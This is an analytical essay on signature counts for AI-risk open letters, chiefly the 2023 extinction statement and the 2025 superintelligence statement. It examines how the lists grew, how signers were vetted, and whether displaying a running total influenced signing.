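Staff also had to decide whether each person was notable enough. According to the helper, the organisers thought the statement would have more "authority (and coordination value)" if every signatory met a certain bar, but the helper did not say what that bar was. Judging by the list, it depended more on a person's position than on their knowledge of AI. Most of the signatories are professors, company heads, senior officials or researchers at well-known AI companies, but the professors include one of art and one of health and exercise science, and the musician Grimes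 also signed.

The form, at least in its 2024 version, did not mention the bar for being listed, only a verification email and a possible "small delay". A nurse or a student could therefore presumably sign, confirm an email address, receive the center's thanks and never appear on the page.

Some people were not confirming their email addresses, so soon after the launch the organisers made the confirmation emails more noticeable and added a line to the form telling signers to expect one. Changes like these can lengthen a list even if no more people want to sign. For example, if 100 qualified people fill in the form and better emails raise the number who confirm from 60 to 80, the center can publish 20 more names. This may explain part of the growth after 31 May.

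### The dispute over slow publication

Soon after the release, a forum commenter complained that the center had published no new signatures since at least the day before the announcement. He wrote that if he asked someone well known in their field to sign, and they did, their name did not appear, which understandably frustrated them. One person had already told him that the signatories were impressive but the organisation behind the list seemed untrustworthy. He called this the second such failure, apparently referring to the pause letter.

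The helper replied that staff had published new names since the launch, were working around the clock on the rest, and expected to publish all the noteworthy ones within days. In response to the complaint, staff added a notice to the form and the email that signatures would not show up immediately. The commenter thanked the helper and conceded that he had checked only the bottom of the list, where he saw few or no additions. He still thought the center should have found more people, perhaps volunteers, to handle the first surge, because attention would "drop fast".

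Checking the bottom of the list was an unreliable way to find new names. On 31 May the last name was Aleksandra Pizurica, a professor at Ghent University. By October 2024 only a few names were below hers, and staff had added more than 300 above it. If they did the same in the first days, the commenter could easily have missed new names. But he can't have missed many. If the list had at least 351 names when Roose counted "more than 350", it gained at most 25 by the following afternoon, and it may have gained none.

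His worry about attention was also reasonable. Interest in the pause letter seems to have faded quickly, and news coverage of the extinction statement was probably brief too. Most people who looked at the list may have done so in its first few days, when it consisted mainly of launch signatories. A name that staff added a week later would then have reached far fewer readers.

Unlike the pause letter, the extinction statement displayed no total that could fall behind, so the delay mattered because of which names were missing. A physicist who would have signed after seeing a colleague's name could not see it until staff had checked and published it.

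### Common knowledge

The center said it aimed to create common knowledge of experts' concern. Strictly, a fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Knowing that others know it too matters when people are reluctant to act alone.

Suppose all ten researchers in a department worry about extinction, but each will say so openly only if she expects at least three of the others to do the same. Because nobody has spoken, each thinks she may be the only one who worries, and they all stay quiet. Then each receives a private email with the result of an anonymous survey, in which all ten said they were worried. Everyone who reads it knows that the others are worried too, but she can't be sure that they have read it, so she can't count on them to speak. If the head of department instead reads out the result at a meeting, everyone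 sees everyone else hear it, and each has much better reason to expect others to speak up too.

Readers learn more from a list of signatures than from an announcement, because the people on the list have already spoken. If four of the ten are on it, each of the other six can see that more than three have come forward and doesn't need to guess what their colleagues will do. They would learn nothing about their own department from the number 376 alone.

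The people behind the statement described a similar problem. In *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that many researchers had been "silently speaking among each other" and that the organisers had to get them to speak openly. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped push for the statement, said people used to mock his concerns. He added that some scientists hesitated because they did not want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or doing "something magic".

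Famous names and colleagues' names help with different parts of this problem. After Hinton signed, it became harder in any department to dismiss the worry as a sign that someone did not understand AI. But a junior researcher who fears ridicule from colleagues may care more about whether those colleagues have signed. The commenter who complained about slow publication argued that academics would benefit from knowing who at their own institution had signed, since most of them were unlikely to collaborate with Hinton, Stuart Russell or Demis Hassabis.

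Readers at some institutions could find far more colleagues on the list than readers at others. On 31 May it had 11 people from the University of Toronto, including Hinton, 15 from OpenAI and none from Meta. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed. By October 2024 the list had 15 people from Toronto, 29 from OpenAI and two from Meta.

These figures allow a rough test of whether colleagues' names encouraged people to sign. If they did, groups with many early signers should have grown faster than the list as a whole, which grew by 83 per cent. OpenAI's group grew only slightly faster, by 93 per cent, and Toronto's grew by just 36 per cent, so there is no sign that colleagues brought each other in on a large scale. The test is weak, though, because the numbers are small and the center may have approached most of the likely signers at both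 places before the launch. It also can't detect people who began to speak openly about the risk without signing anything, which is what the statement was meant to encourage.

The list's layout made colleagues hard to find in any case. The center put the best-known people first and did not group the rest by institution. A 2024 printout shows about 190 names before the button that loads more, and the January 2026 copy shows 50, nearly all of them prominent. A reader who did not press the button would see Hinton and Altman but probably none of her own colleagues.

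Some signers may also have agreed to different things. Hendrycks kept the statement to one sentence so that scientists who disagreed about the most likely dangers and the best remedies could all sign it. Krueger was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk". The security expert Bruce Schneier later explained on his blog, according to a forum reader, that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than the word "extinction". His name was still on the list in October 2024. Someone who saw a colleague's name on the list could therefore tell that the colleague was broadly worried, but not how likely the colleague thought extinction was.

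*AISN #28* (2023), the Center for AI Safety's review of its year, claimed that the statement had placed extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window", the range of views that people can express without seeming extreme. As evidence it cited a front-page story in The New York Times, a response from Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and a speech by the president of the European Commission that quoted the statement in full. Such events could plausibly create common knowledge, because people who read a front page know that many others are reading it too. But the review did not measure whether researchers had become more willing to speak, and it did not mention the number of signatures.

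### The case for a short list

One forum reader, who had signed the pause letter and thought it useful, preferred some things about the extinction statement. The reader expected that the center, by concentrating on relevant public figures, could check names quickly and leave people "less overwhelmed by sheer numbers". The first expectation was too optimistic, but the second is easier to defend, because someone can skim 376 names in a few minutes and recognise many of them, while hardly anyone will read 30,000.

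The short text probably did as much as the selection to bring in prominent people. The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed the pause letter and had rejected its call, but senior figures at all three companies signed the extinction statement. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had criticised Musk's signature on the pause letter, was on the list by 31 May. Moshe Vardi, who had signed the earlier letter despite disagreeing with almost every line, was on it by October 2024, but Musk was not. Forum readers guessed that the center had failed to reach Musk or had not asked him because he was too controversial, but there is no evidence for either guess.

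The statement reached the front page of The New York Times even though it had about a third as many names as the pause letter had in its first press reports. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed a warning about their own products, and another 10,000 signatures from the public would hardly have made that more newsworthy.

### A limit set by the organisers

The length of the published list depended on how many people filled in the form, how many confirmed their address, how many qualified for inclusion and how many names staff had time to process. Only the first number comes close to measuring willingness to sign. If the center had accepted 689 names, the page would look the same whether 1,000 or 100,000 people had submitted theirs. The plateau is therefore very weak evidence about how many people were willing to sign.

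The bar for signing kept out nearly all of the public, which explains why the list never reached the tens of thousands, but not why it stood at 689 rather than 3,000. Universities employ far more than 3,000 professors, and the center accepted them from almost any discipline. Perhaps few other qualified people heard of the statement once the news had moved on, or few agreed with it, or staff stopped reviewing new names. The center could use its records to narrow down the reasons by comparing when qualified people signed with when it published their names.

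The case also does not show whether a visible total attracts signers. The list nearly doubled without a counter, so growth does not require one, but a counter might have made the list grow faster or slower. A displayed total of 376 could have looked weak beside the pause letter's tens of thousands, even though the shorter list included company leaders who had refused to support the pause letter.

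## The superintelligence statement of October 2025: from hundreds of names to more than 130,000

The superintelligence statement has about four times as many signatures as the other two statements combined. Its page shows a running total above and below the text, so anyone who signed there almost certainly saw how many others had signed. The total reached about 65,000 in nine days, barely moved for the rest of 2025, and then roughly doubled by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute has apparently never explained the second rise, so it is hard to tell whether new people kept finding the statement or staff added names from somewhere else.

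### Launch day

The first reports appeared early on Wednesday 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) went online at 4:01 am UTC, and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities had signed. Nearly all of them must have signed before the launch.

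The Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters dates the statement 22 September, exactly a month before the release. This may be a typing error or the day staff began collecting names privately. If they started then, they collected about 23 names a day before the release. Once the public could sign, roughly 23 names arrived every two minutes.

Later on launch day, The National (2025) reported more than 1,500 signatures. The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, probably from the same day, gave more than 2,000. At 6:10 pm the institute posted on X that the statement had "15,000+" signatures. The time zone is unclear, but the post went out 14 to 21 hours after Bloomberg's report, so people signed at an average rate of 700 to 1,000 an hour.

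A blog post, *Over 1,000 Public Figures Sign Petition* (2025), contradicts this. It put the total at 3,193 by noon on 23 October, a day after the institute had claimed nearly five times as many. The blogger may have got the date wrong, since 3,193 would fit between The Daily Beast's figure and the institute's on 22 October. Or the blogger may have counted only names that staff had already checked, while the institute counted everyone who had filled in the form, as it seems to have done with the pause letter. The blog is a weak source, and the counts from the following days fit the institute's figure much better.

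### From 15,000 to 65,000

Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, reported more than 29,000 signatures in an article that gave the release date only as "Wednesday", so it probably appeared within a week of the release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave an exact figure of 32,214, presumably from the statement's page, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Another blog carried the same article on Monday 27 October, so his count dates from that day or earlier. The Center for AI Safety gave "over 50,000" in a newsletter that also mentions OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, which OpenAI announced on 28 October.

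The Future of Life Institute's newsletter must date from about 31 October, because it said three weeks were left to apply for fellowships that closed on 21 November. Its headline gives "Over 65,000" signatures, but its main text gives "almost 65,000". Perhaps the total passed 65,000 while staff were preparing the issue, or someone rounded up for the headline. The difference is too small to affect the daily rates.

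On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, *How many total signatures will the "Statement on Superintelligence" have by Halloween* (2025) closed with the answer "30,000 – 99,999" for the total at the end of 31 October. This range is too wide to tell 50,000 from 65,000, but it makes a large exaggeration in the newsletter unlikely.

About 7,000 people a day signed on average over the first nine days. If the first day accounts for 15,000, the average for the rest is about 5,500. Signing may have slowed down or sped up during that time, depending on when Mowshowitz took his count. If he took it on 24 October, the rate fell from about 8,600 a day before the count to 4,700 a day after it. If he took it on 27 October, the rate rose from about 3,400 to 8,200. Petitions more commonly slow down, but a popular video or a batch of names from a partner site could have sped up signing.

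### A quiet winter and a second rise

Growth had nearly stopped by the end of the year. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a January 2026 paper on whether AI systems should have legal personality, put the number of people who signed in late 2025 at "some 68,000", only about 3,000 more than the total in the institute's October newsletter. That means about 200 people a day had signed since the end of October if the figure dates from mid-November, or about 50 a day if it dates from the end of December.

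By mid-June 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters. The total had grown by an average of about 300 a day since the end of October, but nearly all of the increase came after the count of 68,000. From then on the total rose by an average of 310 to 400 a day. If the count of 68,000 dates from December, that is several times faster than in the last weeks of 2025.

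A copy of the Future of Life Institute's statement page, which a web service stored in July 2026, shows only 71,390 signatures, but this number is probably out of date. Many websites load their counters separately from the rest of the page, so a stored copy can keep a figure that visitors no longer see. The total was 68,000 in late 2025, so 71,390 probably dates from the winter or early spring. If it was the true total in July, either the institute had removed more than 62,000 names within weeks, or its two pages count different things.

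| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, morning | more than 700 | AFP |
| 22 October 2025 | more than 1,500 | The National |
| 22 October 2025 (probably) | more than 2,000 | The Daily Beast |
| 22 October 2025, 6:10 pm | more than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute (post on X) |
| 23 October 2025, noon | 3,193 (doubtful) | *Over 1,000 Public Figures Sign Petition* |
| Within about a week of launch | more than 29,000 | Turning Point USA |
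| By 27 October 2025 | 32,214 | Mowshowitz |
| 28 October 2025 or soon after | over 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| About 31 October 2025 | about 65,000 | Future of Life Institute (newsletter) |
| Late 2025 | about 68,000 | *From Slaves to Synths?* |
| Unknown, probably early 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute (statement page) |
| Mid-June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute (list of letters) |

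The daily rates below leave out the doubtful figure and the undated one.

| Period | New signatures | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch day | about 14,300 | about 14,300 |
| 22 to 31 October 2025 | about 50,000 | about 5,500 |
| 31 October to late 2025 | about 3,000 | 50 to 200 |
| Late 2025 to mid-June 2026 | about 66,000 | 310 to 400 |

A curve fitted to the total in December 2025 would have put the maximum at about 70,000. Unless the institute changed how it counts, that estimate would have been nearly half too low, and the flat total did not mean that everyone willing to sign had done so.

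The page showed a higher total in November than at any time in October, yet signing fell by at least 96 per cent. If a high total encourages people to sign, the effect was far too weak to make up for the loss of attention. There could still have been an effect, because the number of visitors probably fell too, and the November visitors may have been more willing to sign than the October ones.

### Signatures from other petitions

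Names from Ekō's copy of the petition, which made up 5,000 of the 71,390, probably counted towards the total from the start. On the evening of launch day, plex suspected this, and according to the rules of the Manifold question, the number at the top of the page included them.

The figure of exactly 5,000 signatures from Ekō probably didn't come from a live feed. Either the institute rounded it down, or staff entered it by hand from time to time. If they entered it by hand, some of the jumps in the total reflect these updates rather than busier days. Without the 5,000, the institute's own form had collected 66,390 signatures by then.

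Ekō's share was therefore only about 7 per cent at that point, too small to explain the growth in October, but it could have been much larger by June. If the institute's own form kept collecting 50 signatures a day from January to mid-June, it would have added about 8,000 names, leaving some 58,000 to explain. A campaign group that emails its members about a petition could supply that many in a few weeks. The institute's list of letters gives only a total, so it neither supports nor rules out this explanation.

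Ekō ran another AI petition, *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), which asks governments to keep humans in control and hold AI companies accountable but does not ask for a prohibition on superintelligence. There is no sign that the institute added these names, which would have meant counting people as supporters of a ban that the petition did not ask for.

Unlike the superintelligence statement, the newer petition has an official target. Ekō tells visitors that one million signatures will give it "a powerful public mandate", and that the more people sign, the harder it becomes for a few billionaires to decide humanity's future. Both claims address the worry that one more name adds nothing.

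A supporter also started a petition on Change.org, *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence*, which addresses the United Nations, the US Congress and other governments. It attracted a few hundred supporters, too few to make much difference to the statement's total.

### Other possible causes of the second rise

The institute's newsletters probably brought in few signatures during the winter. The November issue, Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), left the statement out of its summary of contents, and the December issue, *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), did not mention it. The review of the year might have been expected to include the total, since the institute had recently put it in a headline. Perhaps the institute thought 68,000 was too close to 65,000 to be worth reporting.

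In 2026 the institute began campaigns that could have brought new visitors to its websites, and those visitors could easily have gone on to sign the statement. Hardin's press release page lists the 9 February launch of Protect What's Human, a nationwide US campaign for AI regulation costing several million dollars. On 4 March a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups announced a set of shared principles on AI. Both launches fall between the counts of 68,000 and 134,015, but other AI events in those months could also have led people to sign.

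The institute may also have changed how it counts signatures. It reworked parts of its website in early 2026 and gave the October press release a new date in March. If it began to include signatures it had received but not yet published, the total could have jumped overnight. However, the pause letter's total fell during 2026, so any change that applied to both letters would have had to raise one total and lower the other.

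Whatever caused the rise, the Future of Life Institute does not seem to have used it in its publicity. In the second half of 2026, the menu on the institute's home page listed four recent projects, including Protect What's Human and a safety ranking of AI companies, but not the statement. The latest available figure is 134,015, from June.

### The total as an advertisement

In October the Future of Life Institute had used the total to ask for more signatures. Within a day of the launch it posted "now with 15,000+" on X, where "now" implied that the number was rising. Nine days later it repeated the total in its newsletter's headline, summary of contents and opening of the main item. It called the total "an incredible number of signatures", listed the press coverage, and asked readers to sign and share. In the statement's introduction, the institute also refers to a "growing number" of experts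 and well-known people who oppose racing to build superintelligence.

Some of the Future of Life Institute's promotion left out the signature total. A ready-made post in its sharing kit invites people to join "top AI experts, scientists, leaders & creatives". Such a post does not go out of date as more people sign, and it may appeal more to people who care who else has signed. The newsletter also linked to a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations, which its maker called possibly the most important they had ever made. The video explains why the issue is urgent and why viewers should sign.

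About 50,000 people signed in the nine days after the post on X, but that does not show that the post, or the number in it, persuaded any of them. News about the statement was spreading around the world at the same time, and people who saw the post may also have seen Prince Harry's name on television and been about to sign anyway. The institute also had a reason to announce the total only when it was rising fast, so the fast growth may have led to the announcement rather than resulted from it.

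Suppose 800 people an hour were signing before the post and 600 an hour after it. The post may have had no effect as interest faded, or it may have doubled a rate that would otherwise have dropped to 300. The signature record would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't show how many people would have signed without the post.

The newsletter went to more than 60,000 subscribers as the news coverage was ending, with a total of 65,000 in the headline. The count then rose by only about 3,000 by late 2025. Even if the newsletter caused the whole increase, it persuaded no more than one subscriber in twenty. This is a harsh test, since many subscribers had presumably signed already. Still, the increase was far smaller than the surge that followed the announcement of 15,000 signatures, and the obvious difference between the two occasions is the amount of publicity.

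The institute could have learned more by randomly splitting its mailing list and including the total in only one half's emails. With 30,000 people in each half and a 2 per cent signing rate, each half would produce 600 signatures, and chance alone would usually make the two counts differ by a few dozen. A gap of 100 or more would therefore have been fairly good evidence that including the total affected signing. There is no sign that the institute tried this, although the newsletter was the only place where it controlled exactly who saw the total.

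One reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter commented that they were proud to be among the first 1,000 people to sign, and felt that most people were finally in the same boat. This reader enjoyed both having signed early and seeing the total grow. Granovetter's model allows for people who act early, but doesn't account for the appeal of being early. If many signers felt this way, a low number on the page would have attracted some people who were indifferent to a high one.

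### What the press reported

News reports gave different totals depending on when they appeared. AFP's story gave 700 signers, while Turning Point USA's article gave more than 29,000. Comparing their readers would make a poor natural experiment on whether the total influenced signing, because the two audiences have different politics and the statement was more familiar by the time the second article came out.

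The headlines were about people. None of the five from Bloomberg, AFP, The Daily Beast, Semafor (*New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025) and Gizmodo (*Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*) gives the number of signatures. Semafor focused on the prominent signers, writing of "hundreds of public figures" at 6:48 pm Eastern time, around the time the institute announced 15,000 signatures.

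The institute understood why these names made news, and asked in its newsletter who would have predicted that Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, would sign the same open letter. Lohmann's account of political signals explains the appeal of such a pair, since observers learn most from participants they did not expect. The public form played little part in recruiting people like these. The institute mentioned five Nobel laureates in its press release and eight in its newsletter, while the total number of signatures rose about ninetyfold.

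Gizmodo also reported that the 2023 pause letter had more than 33,000 signatories and that the companies ignored it, with OpenAI releasing GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the following years. Semafor likewise wrote that Silicon Valley did not heed the letter. This would discourage people who sign because a large total makes success seem likely, but it matters less to people who sign to put their opinion on record. Gizmodo's readers could have reacted either way.

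Some writers used the total as evidence that the proposed prohibition deserved attention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the "tens of thousands" who had signed, then describes what the prohibition could look like in practice. Its argument would be the same whether the exact figure was 50,000 or 70,000. *From Slaves to Synths?* mentions the 68,000 signers but is more doubtful about their demand, because prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore.

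### What the signers agreed to

The Center for AI Safety went further and took the breadth of the signatories as a sign that opinions were changing. Critics had long dismissed worries about superintelligence as lacking scientific and public support, and the center argued that the list was a rebuttal. But showing a change of opinion would require an earlier list with the same demands, and the 2023 letters made different ones. The institute had also chosen whom to approach before the launch, presumably with breadth in mind. The poll it released with the statement is better evidence about the public, at least for the United States. In it, 64 per cent of Americans wanted either no superintelligence at all or none until someone has shown that it is safe and controllable.

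The wording allowed people with different views to sign. Mowshowitz considered the statement more demanding than the extinction statement, which only set a priority, but less demanding than the pause letter, because it would not stop the training of ordinary AI systems now. He had declined to sign the pause letter and thought opponents had used it for years to mock anyone worried about AI. He signed this one, as did Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares would have written a different text but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

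Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that this agreement was easy to get. He thought a real prohibition would need a global body with enormous power to enforce it, and a statement that spelled this out "would not feel nice to sign". The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that many of them care about a problem and then work out a plan. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compared the statement to early calls for a ban on child labour, whose supporters had not yet defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

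If Ball is right, a more detailed statement would attract fewer signatures, and some of the 134,015 signers would reject any actual plan for a ban. Tegmark does not really dispute this in his reply. He implies that the total measures support for the aim and that support for a particular law is a separate question.

The total is tiny even as a measure of support for the aim. If the poll is accurate, more than 150 million American adults agree with the statement, and fewer than one in a thousand of them can have signed it. Most of the others have probably never heard of it or would not bother to fill in a form. Almost everyone who agreed had therefore yet to sign when growth stalled at about 70,000, though the poll can't show how many of them would sign if they saw the page.

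## Earlier and later statements: different totals, and totals that are not shown

The Future of Life Institute has collected signatures on open letters since 2015, and only the superintelligence statement has passed 100,000. Most of the others ended in the hundreds or low thousands. Two stopped a little above 30,000, but the superintelligence statement passed that level in about a week, so those two totals do not seem to mark the limit of how many willing signers the institute can reach. Several statements from 2026 are harder to compare because their organisers show no total.

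### The institute's other totals

The Future of Life Institute lists its letters on a page called *FLI Open Letters*. The largest of the older totals there is 34,378 signatures, for a 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

| Statement | Launch | Date on the list | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities for AI | January 2015 | 28 October 2015 | 11,251 |
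| Autonomous weapons letter | July 2015 | 9 February 2016 | 34,378 |
| Asilomar AI principles | January 2017 | 11 August 2017 | 5,720 |
| UN ban on nuclear weapons | Before July 2017 | 19 June 2018 | 3,789 |
| AI companies' letter to the UN on weapons | August 2017 | 20 August 2017 | 110 |
| Autonomous weapons pledge | July 2018 | 6 June 2018 | 5,218 |
| Health workers' letter on autonomous weapons | March 2019 | 13 March 2019 | 276 |
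| Nuclear escalation | October 2022 | 18 October 2022 | 998 |
| Existential threats | February 2024 | 14 February 2024 | 2,672 |

Growth rates calculated from the dates on the list would be misleading. The research priorities letter is dated October 2015, but an entry from that June already mentions it. The letter on a nuclear ban is dated June 2018, but its text criticizes the lack of a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and the UN had adopted one in July 2017. The pledge, by contrast, is dated about six weeks before its launch.

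The totals probably date from 2024 or 2025, although this copy of the list was saved in May 2026. The list leaves out the superintelligence statement and gives the number of newsletter subscribers as "40,000+", when the institute was claiming more than 60,000 by October 2025. It already shows 31,810 signatures for the pause letter, so that letter's total must have fallen earlier than the saved copies of its own page suggested. The total then stayed the same until August 2026. An open form would normally bring in a few more signatures, so the institute has probably stopped updating the counter.

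The superintelligence statement's total also stopped changing. Copies of the Future of Life Institute's site from 12 February and 25 July 2026 both show 134,015 signatures. The second rise was therefore over by mid-February, and it ran at some 700 to 1,500 names a day rather than the 310 to 400 that the June date implied. The coalition's principles of 4 March can't have caused it, and the campaign that began on 9 February had only three days to contribute. Such an abrupt rise, followed by no change, looks more like a batch of names or a new way of counting than like people signing one by one.

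### Is there a ceiling near 30,000?

The weapons letter and the pause letter were published nearly eight years apart, and their final signature totals were within about 8 per cent of each other. Someone who knew only these two totals could reasonably conclude that they showed the size of the institute's audience.

But these are only two of eleven totals, and at least two were likely to be close by chance. Suppose the lowest is 110, the highest is 134,015, and the other nine fall at random between them on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space. At least one pair will then come within 8 per cent of each other about two-thirds of the time. The totals for the Asilomar principles and the weapons pledge are almost that close, both a little over 5,000, and nobody treats that number as a limit on signatures.

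The superintelligence statement's total is about four times that of either letter, so signature totals have no fixed ceiling at the letters' level. Even the lower figure on the statement's own page, 71,390, is more than double either letter's total.

It is harder to dismiss the idea that signatures have a ceiling that rises with the institute's audience. The institute claimed 25,000 newsletter subscribers around the time of the pause letter, or about 1.3 signatures per subscriber. At that ratio, 60,000 subscribers would give about 76,000 signatures, close to where the superintelligence statement stalled in late 2025. The weapons letter doesn't fit this pattern unless the institute already had 27,000 subscribers when it was barely a year old. A successful letter also brings in subscribers, so the newsletter may have grown because of the signatures.

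The institute's four statements on autonomous weapons are a better guide to why totals differ, because they share a subject. Their totals range from 110 to 34,378. The two smallest were meant for AI companies and health workers, so few people could sign them. The pledge was open to a wider public, but its signers promised not to take part in developing such weapons, and it drew less than a sixth as many names as the letter from three years earlier. Some of that gap may reflect less news coverage, or people not signing because they felt they already had.

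Public interest in AI was almost certainly higher in 2025 than in 2015, which must have helped the superintelligence statement, but it can't be the whole explanation. In February 2024, less than a year after the pause letter, the institute and The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures, called on world leaders to deal with the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. Their call got 2,672 signatures. The letter on nuclear escalation got 998, although it appeared during the war in Ukraine, when the danger was in the news every day.

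Partner groups also contribute different things. The Elders have prestige, and Ekō has a list of people who are used to signing petitions. Ekō's AI campaign pages ask only for an email address, a name and a country. The institute runs an email check on every signature it publishes, so signing most of its own letters probably took about the same effort, and ease of signing is a poor explanation for the differences in those letters' totals.

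The wording differed more. People could read the superintelligence statement in a few seconds, and it was not tied to a date. The pause letter ran to several paragraphs and proposed a period that was over by the autumn. There are 23 Asilomar principles, and disliking any one of them was a reason not to sign. But the superintelligence statement also had a partner with a mailing list and a more interested public, and its total does not show how much each factor contributed. Nor does it show that the two earlier letters could have gained more signatures, since everyone willing to sign those texts may already have done so.

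### The Pro-Human AI Declaration: hidden on one site and shown on another

When a letter closes, the Future of Life Institute's list replaces its signature total with the word "Closed". The list therefore doesn't show how many people signed the AI licensing letter of October 2023, a joint effort with the youth group Encode Justice. In June and July 2026, the institute instead marked the total of the Pro-Human AI Declaration as "Hidden".

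*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains the principles that the coalition announced on 4 March, does show a count on its own site. It lists Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman "and 904 more", or 908 people in total, along with 313 organisations. One of its 33 principles repeats the demand of the superintelligence statement almost word for word, yet the statement has well over a hundred times as many signers. The main reason must be that the declaration's signing form is only for organisations and prominent individuals.

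The institute has not explained the label. It may have thought that 908 would look small directly above 134,015, although the two figures count different kinds of people. Or the label may mean only that another site hosts the declaration's signatures.

Most of the organisations joined early. i-SCOOP's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reported more than 40 soon after the launch. By April the site listed about 310, at least a dozen of them twice. The total was 313 in July and the same on 5 December. Not all of them accept the whole text. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union federation, supports "the spirit" of the principles and added its own statement about workers.

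The April copy, which also contains the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), lists the names without a total, so the site seems to have added its count between April and July. Comparing signing before and after the total appeared would show little, because organisations had almost stopped joining by April and there was hardly any growth left for the total to affect. The count may also be out of date. On 9 September a researcher announced that he had left the AI company Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and company heads then called for a slowdown. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*. The declaration's figures were the same before and after, which suggests that nobody was updating them.

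### Campaigns for the public that show no total

Ordinary people can support the declaration through Ekō. Ekō writes in *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) that the declaration's creators asked it to help build "the largest public campaign on AI in history". A Change.org petition, *Sign if you agree*, makes the same appeal, and Ekō's petition with a target of one million signatures is part of the same campaign.

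Saved copies of Ekō's pages show no total, though they could be missing a counter that loads separately. If the pages have no counter, visitors learn that the campaign wants a million names but not how many it has. Without some idea of that number, they can't judge, as Lohmann's players try to, whether their own name is likely to change the result.

Team Human, a campaign led by YouTube creators, depends on numbers even more openly. In October 2026, its page *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asked visitors to call for a global slowdown through international agreements, and promised that the Center for AI Safety would deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn. The organisers argue that governments will not act "without seeing how much the public cares", but the page gives no signature total and no reason for omitting it.

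Instead of a signature total, the page shows each channel's subscriber count beside its name, starting with 83.1 million for Mark Rober. It also cites a poll in which 68 per cent backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, though subscribers have not signed anything and many must follow several of the channels. Still, a visitor who wants to know whether the cause is popular may find 300 million more encouraging than the actual number of signatures in the first weeks.

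The form asks for a postal code so that the campaign can deliver each signature to the signer's own representative. A member of Congress would presumably care more about 800 names from one district than about a worldwide total, and the campaign can report those 800 without showing visitors a total.

### The November statement about Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety's next statement also had no counter. It went online on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, described a coalition that included AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

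On launch day, *The MisAnthropic Statement* had about 90 names and a sign-up form but showed no total, so visitors had to count. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), an article on the Swiss site Watson, reported about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November. Five days later, the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), gave the total as more than 1,000. The list therefore gained about 340 names in its first day or two and then an average of at least 110 a day.

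The center's extinction statement had 689 names after sixteen months, while the newer statement passed 1,000 in six days. Neither statement showed a running total, so a counter can't explain the faster growth. Staff may have been less selective this time, since the form requires only a name and an email address and doesn't mention a work address. The newer text was also more pointed, and the share sale gave people a reason to sign at once.

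### Other totals from 2026

In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signers on 29 July, and Team Human put the total at more than 1,300 by early October. A little under half of the first signers worked at Anthropic, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Whether a nervous employee signs probably depends most on the share of colleagues who already have. An employee at one of the other companies could easily overestimate that share from the combined total.

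The Leiden Declaration, a mathematicians' declaration on AI, had 4,443 names in July, with the total shown at the top of its *Signatories* page. The entries show how the organisers checked them, for example through a verified email address or a researcher's ORCID identifier. In October, the page for a much smaller appeal, Resistbot's *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, read "686 so far!" and included a request for help reaching 1,000.

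| Statement | Latest total in 2026 | Intended signers | Total on its own page |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | 908 people and 313 organisations (5 December) | Organisations and prominent people | Yes |
| Ekō's public version | No figure | Anyone | No, but a target of one million |
| Team Human | No figure | Anyone | No |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | More than 1,000 (24 November) | Not restricted on the form | No |
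| Leiden Declaration | 4,443 (July) | Mathematicians | Yes |
| Resistbot petition | 686 (October) | US public | Yes, with a target of 1,000 |

### What a comparison of shown and hidden totals would need

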